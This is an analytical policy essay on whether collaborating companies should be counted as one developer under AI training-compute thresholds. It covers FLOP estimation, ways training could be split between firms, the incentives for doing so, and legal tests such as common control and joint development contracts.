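# Counting collaborating companies as one developer under AI compute thresholds

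## Compute thresholds and the meaning of developer

A compute threshold in an AI law is an amount of computation above which whoever trains a model takes on legal duties. Those who stay below it avoid most or all of these duties. The European Union and several American states have adopted such thresholds, largely because they let regulators identify the most powerful models without testing every model on the market. Most laws call whoever bears the duties the developer, while the European term is provider. The developer is easy to identify when one company trains a model alone, but when two companies train a model together, whether the law applies at all can depend on who counts as the developer.

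### Measuring training

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that can run into the hundreds of billions. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

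For the most common type of language model, a short formula gives a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to correct that parameter costs about four operations more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked case, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

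6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours. At a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

The choice of method hardly matters when one company makes a model, but it matters more when several do. The 6PD formula is based on the model's parameters and training data, so it gives the same answer whoever owned the machines. The hardware method is based on the machines used, and each company that owned or rented some of them can produce an accurate figure for its own share. If the number of chips changes during training, the European Commission has providers calculate the compute for each period separately and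 add up the results. The same approach would work if the periods took place at different companies, but someone has to be required to add up the figures.

### Why legislators use compute, and what it misses

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because compute is linked to ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way, described by scaling laws, as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Practical ability improves less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model: the smaller versions could barely add or multiply, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to how the tests are scored. Either way, knowing only the training compute allows a reasonable guess at a model's general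 capability, but a much worse guess at whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

Compute is also convenient to regulate. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can find out whether a law will apply before spending the money. If the law depended on a test of the model's abilities, the developer would have to train a model first to find out. Because training at the top end costs many millions of dollars, a high threshold doesn't cover universities and small firms.

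Outsiders can, in principle, check the figure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what companies that rent out computing power could do for regulators, describes a method in which the cloud company adds up all the compute that one customer has used. The company doesn't need to know what the customer was doing, because the total is an upper bound on any single job. For example, a customer who has used 10²⁴ FLOP in all cannot have trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model there. Few customers of any one provider rent enough chips to train a leading model, so only a few need a closer look. But a low total rules out a large model only if that customer did all the training with that provider.

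Training compute has well-known weaknesses as a measure, and its supporters admit them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model after its release. Training methods also keep improving. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Three years at that pace would bring four doublings, so an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴. A threshold that nobody updated would then miss models it was meant to catch.

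These sources roughly agree that compute is useful as an inexpensive first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine, but is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous. That seems right, and it affects how precise the definition of developer needs to be. A filter can tolerate some false alarms, since a closer look can clear them up, but it is much less useful if the companies it is meant to catch can choose to avoid it. *Legal Considerations* raises a related worry by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A company that wants to avoid a law's duties has a strong reason to keep its official compute total down, and it can do so in some ways that don't involve building a weaker model.

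### The two main thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

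The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and California's legislature used it in a bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The same threshold is now in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

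Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the 6PD formula, that corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens. The estimate puts the model well over the European threshold and well under the American one.

The European Commission asks that a provider's compute estimate be accurate only to within 30%, partly because the provider may have to make it before training is over. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold of 10²⁵. Under Biden's order, compute was the only test for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, even if its compute is below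 the threshold.

### What to count, and whose

Applying a compute threshold requires deciding which operations to count and whose operations to add together. These questions are easy to confuse because a mistake about either can produce the same wrong total.

Most of the technical writing concerns which operations to count, and there is no universally accepted standard. Researchers often use "training compute" to mean only the last big run that produced the model, leaving out test runs and later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples). The European Commission's rule is much broader and generally has providers include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples on its own machines and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it merges earlier models' parameters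 to build a new one, the compute that went into those models counts too.

The same guidelines leave out a good deal:

- safety testing and other checks that don't improve the model
- research experiments that only taught the staff something
- the making of artificial data that anyone can obtain
- the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from, a technique called distillation

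Some items on that list are debatable, and the last is a generous exclusion. Still, an auditor with a complete list and a single company to apply it to could calculate a figure.

When two companies train a model together, a list of what counts as training compute doesn't settle whether they meet a threshold. Suppose each uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all of it plainly training, on one shared model. If each company answers only for its own operations, both are below 10²⁶ and neither has any duties under a law with that threshold. If the law treats them as one developer, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the duties apply. The model and any risk it poses are the same in both cases. Legislators can address this by defining the model so that all its training compute counts, whoever supplied it, or by defining the developer to include companies that collaborate. Existing statutes differ in how far their wording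 does either.

Counting collaborating companies as one developer is consistent with the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* against thresholds based on properties of the developer. The report gives that advice because small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. That advice applies to rules that exempt small companies. When partners are counted as one developer, the threshold still depends on the compute behind the model, but the regulator counts all of it. If anything, the report's point favours such a rule, since a rule based on company size would overlook a group of small partners.

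A definition of developer has to work for ordinary partnerships as well as for arrangements meant to evade the law. Few organisations own enough chips to train a large model, so the others have to get access to someone else's. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interview study of 14 open language model projects, found that national supercomputing centres seek out such projects as partners, partly to show what their machines can do. Cloud and hardware companies have also been partners, and some helped set up and tune the training as well as supplying the chips.

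### The definition by Casper, Bailey and Schreier

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes a direct proposal about whose compute to count, in one sentence and two footnotes. The rest of the paper is about what to count. It sets out seven principles for accounting standards, aiming to leave little room for gaming, avoid punishing developers for work that makes a model safer, and get consistent results across companies and countries.

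In the paper, "developer" means either a single legal entity (a company, university or other body that can hold rights and duties in its own name) or several legal entities in a formal partnership to develop a model. On this reading, two companies in such a partnership with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each are one developer with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

According to a footnote in the paper, collaborating companies count as one developer so that they can't escape a requirement by developing together what would have triggered it if one of them had developed it alone. This fits the paper's general concern with gaming, but the definition doesn't depend on motive, so companies that collaborate for good reasons also count as one developer. That is a strength because regulators would seldom be able to prove an intention to evade.

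The other footnote explains that "formal" means the entities must have a contractual agreement with each other. Casper and colleagues first released the paper in February 2025, and the fifth version, apparently from August 2026, keeps the definition but uses the phrase "formal agreement". The new wording may be slightly broader, because organisations can sign a memorandum of understanding that is formal but not enforceable as a contract.

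Some such condition is necessary. Without it, a company that downloads a freely available model and trains it further might be counted as one developer with the model's makers, whom it has never met. But an agreement alone does little to show that companies are developing a model together. A company that rents chips has a contract with the owner of the data centre, and few people would say that this makes the owner a developer of the model. The test therefore depends mostly on the phrase about a partnership to develop a model, which the paper does not explain further. A cloud company that helps to tune the training, like those in the *Cartography* interviews, could plausibly be counted as a partner or not. Companies that coordinate without any agreement seem not to be covered at all.

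The paper acknowledges other gaps. It doesn't test its definition against the wording of any particular law, and it leaves detailed standards for crowdsourced and federated development to others. In crowdsourced development, many volunteers lend computing time to one training run. In federated development, each participant trains on its own data and machines and shares only the resulting updates to a common model. Both fit the definition poorly. A thousand volunteers may each have accepted the same website's terms without agreeing to anything among themselves, and it isn't obvious that this makes them a partnership, or which of them a regulator should contact.

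## How dividing the work between companies defeats a threshold

The case for counting partners as one developer is an argument with four premises, most of which Casper and colleagues leave unstated:

1. A law's duties fall on a legal entity only when that entity's own training compute passes the threshold.
2. Companies can divide the development of a model between them without losing much capability.
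3. A contract makes the division dependable, because each partner can count on the other's part of the work and on a share of the result.
4. Avoiding the duties is worth more to the partners than dividing the work costs them.

If all four premises are true, some companies will divide the work on their models, and the law won't apply to models that legislators wrote it for. The first two premises alone support a weaker claim, that a jointly built model can end up outside the law whether or not anyone intended it. The weaker claim matters because it doesn't depend on the last premise, which is the hardest to defend.

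Suppose company A trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and hands the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, to company B. B continues training from it with another 6 × 10²⁵:

7 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁵ = 1.3 × 10²⁶

If the model has a trillion parameters, A trained it on about 11.7 trillion tokens and B on 10 trillion, according to the 6PD formula. Training the model took 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but neither company reached the American threshold of 10²⁶. If A had done all the training itself, it would have exceeded the threshold by 30%.

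Whether the companies escape the threshold depends on the wording of the law. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) interpret California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, as counting further training only if the starting model had already passed 10²⁶ operations. A's model had not, so on that reading B's training would not have counted.

### Three ways to divide a model

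Successive training, as in the example, is the simplest way to divide the work. It should do little harm to the model's quality, because large training runs often stop and restart from saved copies. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, mention that Meta's run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. When A hands the run to B, the machines and staff also change, and B has to know how A set up the run, but the training calculations are the same.

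At least one commercial model has already been built in a similar way. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* describes a coding model that the software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor therefore supplied roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot, far more than light fine-tuning would use.

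B can also enlarge the model before continuing the training, by adding new parameters to those A has trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Many of them used small models such as BERT-Base, so any estimate of the savings at 10²⁶ FLOP is a guess.

Partners can also divide the work between a teacher and a student. A trains a large model, and B trains a smaller one on its outputs. If A uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B uses 3 × 10²⁵, the project has used 1.2 × 10²⁶, but B's model appears to have used only 3 × 10²⁵. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best students matched ordinary models while using 60% less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume this method can reduce compute by up to a factor of ten. That figure seems high as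 a general rule. It is based partly on the fact that students can be about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily keep all the teacher's abilities.

The saving also depends on leaving the teacher out of the total, as the European Commission's guidelines do. Casper and colleagues would count it, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million, a figure that omitted the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Both models came from one company, but two companies could leave out the teacher in the same way.

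Finally, the partners could each train a model separately and then merge the results. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes techniques for combining several finished language models into one that performs better than any of them. It also describes a "mixture of agents", in which six openly available models were given one another's answers and together scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat quality. The six models stayed separate, though, so it's unclear whether there was any single model for a compute threshold to apply to.

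Merging works better when the partners do it throughout training. In a method called DiLoCo, every partner starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own data. Partner r arrives at slightly different parameters, θᵣ. The partners then update the common model:

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the partners' models. The partners resume training from the new model, and the cycle repeats until training ends. Ordinary training across many machines requires an exchange after every step, so it needs very fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's inventors let partners go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. With so few exchanges, the partners can be in different cities and have different owners.

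### What shared training runs have achieved

Several groups have trained models this way over the internet, on many people's machines. The largest run in the table below is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained with whoever chose to join. Each participant needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips and exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. Lidin and colleagues also tested two earlier shared models, whose organisers had approved the participants, and models that single organisations trained in one place. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. The compute column applies the 6PD formula to the reported sizes.

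| Model | Who supplied the machines | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributor machines, open to anyone | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | not in the comparison |
| INTELLECT-1 | approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
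| Covenant-72B | open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | one central cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | one central cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as centrally trained models that used somewhat more compute. It was two to four points behind them on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and slightly ahead on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models learned from different data. Llama 2 is also an old baseline, from 2023. Shared training doesn't always produce good results. Consilience, tested at the end of its first run, did no better than guessing on MMLU.

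Pluralis-8B allows a closer comparison because Avraham and colleagues had a centralised reference run. The shared model's prediction error ended within a small margin of the reference, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The pooled machines were less efficient, processing only 63% as many tokens as a central cluster would have with the same nominal computing power. That makes the run more expensive, but it doesn't add much to the training compute that a law would count, because idle chips perform no operations.

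These training runs are all far below any legal threshold. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set by the European threshold and about a two-hundredth of that set by the American one. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their scale had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doubts they will, mainly because volunteers and small owners are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

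But that doubt matters little for A and B, because two companies that can each supply more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP already have the chips and can pay for better connections than home broadband. The closest evidence for partners like them comes from inside large companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that separate groups of chips, each training its own copy at its own pace, produced models comparable to those from standard training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions matched the quality of training in one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a much larger run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that companies will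 enlarge single sites first. In all these cases one organisation spreads its own work across sites, so they show that the technique works but not how well two companies would cooperate.

Findings also differ on how much performance is lost by merging. Epoch cites research in which moving from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. The Google team found comparable performance on the tasks it tested. Both could be right if the tests were too coarse to detect a modest loss, and the methods also differ. A and B would avoid this loss entirely, because in successive training only one company works on the model at a time. The claim that development can be divided therefore looks well supported for successive training and plausible for the other forms.

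### What a contract adds

Dividing the work makes each company depend on the other. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70–100 million. A would then spend $49–70 million on a half-finished model. A needs to know that B will do its part and that A will get something in return. B needs to know when the checkpoint will arrive and how A made it. A contract can settle these questions and who owns the finished model, which is a good reason for Casper and colleagues to base their definition on agreements.

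The agreement also affects how the scheme treats freely available models. One of its principles exempts the compute behind models and data that anyone can get for free, partly because its origins are often impossible to trace. On its own, this exemption would let A publish its checkpoint and B download it without counting A's 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper suggests that regulators still count the compute behind whatever the *same developer* released in a recent period, such as the six months before development of the new model began. Since "developer" includes contractual partners, A's checkpoint would count if A and B had an agreement. Without the collective definition, this rule would cover only a company's own releases.

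It is less clear whether partners always need a contract. Covenant-72B relied largely on software to build trust between strangers. The software measured whether each participant's update reduced the model's errors, marked down participants who seemed to be copying others, and chose whose updates to include. A separate reward system gave people a reason to take part. Pluralis-8B divided the model's layers among the participants so that none of them ever held the whole model, which prevents anyone from leaving with it. Avraham and colleagues present this as a way for contributors to retain the value of a model they trained together. Two companies with tens of millions of dollars at stake would probably still choose a contract.

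Cursor's arrangement is somewhere in between. Kimi K2.5 was openly available, yet Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used it through another company, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". So even when a model is free to download, some of the companies involved may have a contract, but that doesn't show that they agreed to develop a model together.

### Whether avoiding the duties pays

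Splitting the work would be worthwhile only if the duties were quite expensive, and at the American threshold they don't appear to be. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety plans and incident reports required by the state laws cost a company $5 million a year. At Clark's rate, training A and B's model costs $91–130 million, so avoiding the duties would save about 4–5% of that cost. If the partners merged their work across eight sites and needed 50% more compute to make up the loss, they would spend an extra $45–65 million, many times the saving.

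Clark's estimate is a rough one from the debate over SB 1047, but it fits other evidence. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At Clark's rate that would cost $25–36 million, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that the model cost a few tens of millions. If computing has become cheaper since then, the cost of the duties would now be a larger share of the total.

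Successive training needs little or no extra compute, but A would still have to negotiate with B, reveal how it trains models and give up part of the product. For a company that could afford to build the model alone, half of the product is surely worth more than $5 million. Companies that wanted a partner anyway, perhaps because neither had enough chips, have more reason to split the work, since they give up almost nothing extra to get the legal benefit.

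A company that only wants to stay below the threshold also has simpler options. It could stop training just short of 10²⁶ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which prediction error falls with compute raised to the power of 0.15. On that assumption:

(1.3)^−0.15 ≈ 0.96

The joint model would have about 4% less error than one that stopped at the threshold. An improvement of 2% is taken as roughly the smallest that an experiment can reliably detect. A company without a partner could accept the higher error or wait for better training methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better methods are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, about three and a half months of progress would make up for the extra 30% of compute.

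The biggest developers have even less to gain from dividing the work. A company that already has legal duties because of one model has the staff and procedures in place, so keeping its next model below the threshold would save it little. The plausible candidates for dividing the work are medium-sized companies with a single model near the threshold.

Training with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, costs only $7–10 million by Clark's estimate, and the European duties are heavier. The same illustrative $5 million would be 50–70% of the training cost, so a company might accept considerable inconvenience to stay below the threshold. Even then, it couldn't be sure of avoiding the duties, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

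Neither Casper and colleagues nor Pistillo and Villalobos name a company that has divided a model to stay below a threshold; both papers describe only what developers could do. Composer 2's development was technically split between companies in this way, but the public argument about it was over Cursor's failure to credit Moonshot. The lack of a known case isn't strong evidence that companies won't try this, since the laws are new and a company that did it would have little reason to announce it. Still, the claim that companies will split models on purpose is based on reasoning about incentives, and those incentives look weak under current American laws.

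### Models near the thresholds

The more models are close to a threshold, the more companies have a reason to care how regulators count. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models that Epoch believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Six of them, including Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra, are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

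Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Four more, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, have estimates between 5 and 6.4 × 10²⁵. Two partners that each used that much compute would together reach the American threshold.

These figures are rough. Where companies didn't publish enough to calculate compute directly, Epoch often inferred it from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ could easily have used more than 10²⁶. An outsider therefore can't tell from such a list which companies are just under a threshold, let alone whether they meant to be.

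Many more models will pass the thresholds soon. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and over 200 by 2030 (61 to 528). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to raising it.

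It is unclear how this growth affects the incentive. As a fixed threshold falls behind the leading models, smaller companies become able to reach it, and compliance is a larger burden for them. But cheaper compute also makes it easier to pass the threshold alone, so fewer companies would need a partner to build a model of that size. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies would have a strong reason to share that expense, and compliance costs would be tiny by comparison. Each partner would probably pass today's thresholds by itself, so the collective definition would matter for these projects only if legislators had raised the thresholds substantially.

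Counts like these also can't measure how much splitting occurs. Epoch's projection covers distinct large training runs and excludes later training on an existing base model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. If B continued training from A's checkpoint, the resulting model might not be counted separately.

### Stricter duties and caps

Heavier duties would make splitting more attractive. If a law required outside audits, or government approval before release, and the cost to A and B rose from $5 million to $50 million, the savings from splitting would nearly cover even the 50% compute penalty for merging across eight sites. Delay could matter more than fees, since a model that waits six months for approval may no longer be ahead when it is released.

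A cap on compute would give companies a much stronger incentive to split the work than the present laws do. Under those laws, a company that passes 10²⁶ FLOP has some extra compliance work to do but can still sell its model. If 10²⁶ were the most that any developer could use, compliance work would not make a larger model legal, so companies would gain the full value of the extra capability by splitting. Two companies training in succession could put almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP into one model, and eight that merged their work could put in almost 8 × 10²⁶. After the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch cites, the eight companies' total would be equivalent to about 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a single data centre, more than five times the cap. Stopping early would no longer be a good substitute for splitting, because the gap between the capped model and the joint one would grow with the number of partners.

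A legislature that only wants companies to publish safety plans could therefore manage for a while by counting each company separately. One that wants to limit the size of models would have to count partners together from the start, because otherwise the real limit would depend on how many companies were willing to cooperate.

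## Which ties make several companies one developer

A law that counts partners together needs a test for who the partners are. Casper and colleagues rely on a formal agreement, but companies can be connected in other ways, and each kind of connection brings different arrangements under the law. There are four main candidates:

- common control, where one company owns or can direct another, or the same owner is behind both
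- work on another's behalf, where one company trains a model, or part of it, for another
- a contract to develop one model jointly
- acting in concert, where companies follow a common plan without a contract

Any of these ties could connect A and B, which trained the same model one after the other, using 7 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But no tie should be enough to make companies one developer unless they share a model. If one subsidiary of a conglomerate trained a chatbot and another trained a weather model, a regulator would learn nothing about either model by adding up their compute.

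### Common control

The simplest test of control is a fixed ownership percentage. The US Commerce Department adopted one in September 2025 for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Until then, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is legally distinct from its parent. Officials explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new foreign companies, and that the department had to keep publishing rules to add these to the list.

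Under the new Affiliates Rule, the restrictions extend automatically to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. Their stakes are added together, so two listed owners with 30% and 20% are enough, in an example from National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*. A smaller stake or a shared board member is only a red flag that requires the exporter to look more closely.

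The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, suspended it for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the rule has not been repealed and connects the delay to a trade truce with China. The suspension is therefore little evidence against the ownership test itself.

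If A owned 60% of B, a similar rule for AI would combine their compute, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule would count them separately if A owned 49%, even if A chose most of B's board. Such a rule is harder to apply to joint ventures. When four companies each own a quarter of the venture that trains their model, none reaches 50%. The export rule can add stakes together because the government has already listed the owners whose stakes count. An AI law has no such list, so it would have to specify whose stakes to add, perhaps those of every owner that supplies compute for the venture's model.

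Subsidiaries already complicate AI regulation. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. As a first step, the article recommends expanding the Affiliates Rule, which is based on ownership. The article is concerned with access to models rather than training compute, but an ownership rule would also work against a company that split one training run among several subsidiaries.

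Control can also mean the power to make another company's decisions, whoever owns the shares. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long experience with this idea from a similar counting problem. A site whose emissions pass a threshold needs stricter permits, and neighbouring facilities in the same industry count as one site if they are under common control.

In a letter to Pennsylvania's regulator, EPA (2018) considered a landfill that intended to pipe its gas to a planned plant next door, which would turn the gas into fuel. The companies had separate owners, and neither could run the other's equipment. In some earlier cases, EPA had treated this kind of dependence between companies as control. In the letter, it decided that control means the power to dictate another company's decisions on matters that affect its air pollution duties. That power can come from ownership, a contract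 or something else, but influence alone isn't enough. Even a plant that must accept everything a supplier produces is independent if it decides for itself how to run its equipment and whether to expand.

On this reading, A and B are separate. B's work depends completely on A's checkpoint, but A can't dictate how B trains from it.

EPA narrowed its interpretation partly because it thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for decisions it couldn't make. It also saw practical problems, such as a landfill's managers having to certify that somebody else's plant obeyed the law. These are good reasons to be careful about who pays a penalty, but weaker reasons to leave a partner's compute out of a total, since neither company has to run the other for their compute to be added together. The landfill and the plant also pollute separately, whereas all of A's and B's training goes into one model.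 The power to dictate decisions therefore seems too narrow to be the only test for AI.

The narrower test for common control also affects how companies organise themselves. Mondaq's *EPA Modifies Source Determination Test, Narrows Common Control Criteria* said the letter could allow both facilities to escape regulation under two permit programmes. NACAA (2018), an association of state and local air agencies, noted a potential incentive in how companies structure the owner-operator relationship. EPA had already cautioned in a footnote against artificially dividing a site to evade the rules.

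The word "control" also has no single obvious meaning. In a later letter about the Ocean County landfill, EPA (2019) wrote that it would now evaluate the facts differently than it had in 2009, but that it still considered its old finding of a single site reasonable. If an AI statute used the word without defining it, companies would have to guess which meaning applied to them.

### Work on another's behalf

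Suppose B plans a model and pays A to do the first 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to B's specification. Neither company owns any part of the other, but the operations A performs clearly belong in the total for B's model. The regulator would have to show that B commissioned the work and receives the result. The EU's AI Act has a test of this kind, based on whether one party develops a model on behalf of another.

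Casper and colleagues get a similar total without treating the contractor as a developer. They would count all the compute a developer uses through its "activities, purchases, and partnerships", including outsourced training and queries to other companies' models. If the developer can't find out how much compute a supplier used, it can estimate the amount from market prices. At Jack Clark's rate of $70–100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a $35 million training contract corresponds to about 3.5–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

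A test based on commissioned work doesn't cover companies that each work for themselves. Company A might sell a product based on its own checkpoint while company B trains further from that checkpoint to build a different product. Neither company commissioned the other's work, so a law with only this test would count them as separate developers.

### A contract to develop one model

A joint development contract covers partners who deal with each other as equals. The regulator has to show that the companies have an agreement concerning a particular model and that each company helps develop it. It doesn't have to show who controls whom or why the companies divided the work. Successive training, merging, and training a student model on a partner's teacher model would all qualify if the contract provided for them.

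Companies might avoid this test by signing several narrow contracts instead of one broad one. Company A could license its checkpoint to Company B under one contract, lend B engineers under a consulting agreement, and receive a share of B's revenue under a third, without any of them mentioning a joint model. A regulator would have to read the contracts together and look at what the companies were actually doing. Casper and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but their definition doesn't require the whole agreement to be in one document.

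### Acting in concert

Companies act in concert when they follow a common plan, whether or not it is written down. American AI statutes already use the phrase "in concert". If company A trains part of a model and company B finishes it, a regulator would have to show that A trained its part expecting B to finish the model, and that B knew this and relied on it. Similar behaviour isn't enough, since thousands of companies may download the same open model for unrelated reasons.

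The acting-in-concert test is the only one of the four that covers an informal deal in which company A publishes a checkpoint and company B downloads it the next day. It rightly excludes a company that builds on a stranger's work, because the two never divided the work between them. The main difficulty is proving an unwritten plan. If this were the only test, companies might also worry that a conversation at a conference had made them one developer. It is probably more useful as an addition to the contract test, to cover companies that deliberately leave their agreement unwritten.

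### Suppliers, investors and volunteers

Few companies make a large model without outside help. Casper and colleagues define development as curating data, training models, testing AI systems and building the software around the models. They exclude human labour, operations and buying hardware. Read literally, this definition covers the work of data vendors and safety testers but not that of chip makers. Whether a vendor is then part of the "developer" depends on whether a regulator regards its contract as a partnership.

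Many of these cases become easier if a law has separate rules for whose compute counts and who has a developer's duties. For example, when a customer trains a model on a cloud provider's machines, all the operations count towards the customer's model. The provider doesn't need to be a developer for the total to be right, even if its engineers help tune the training. It would look more like a partner if it also helped decide what model to build, or received rights in the model in return for cheap computing time.

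When a chip maker only sells hardware, whoever runs the chips counts the operations. An investor usually contributes money, which isn't counted in FLOP. If the investor contributes computing time instead, the developer counts it like any other compute. A majority stake would create common control, but it wouldn't change the compute total unless the investor was also training part of the model.

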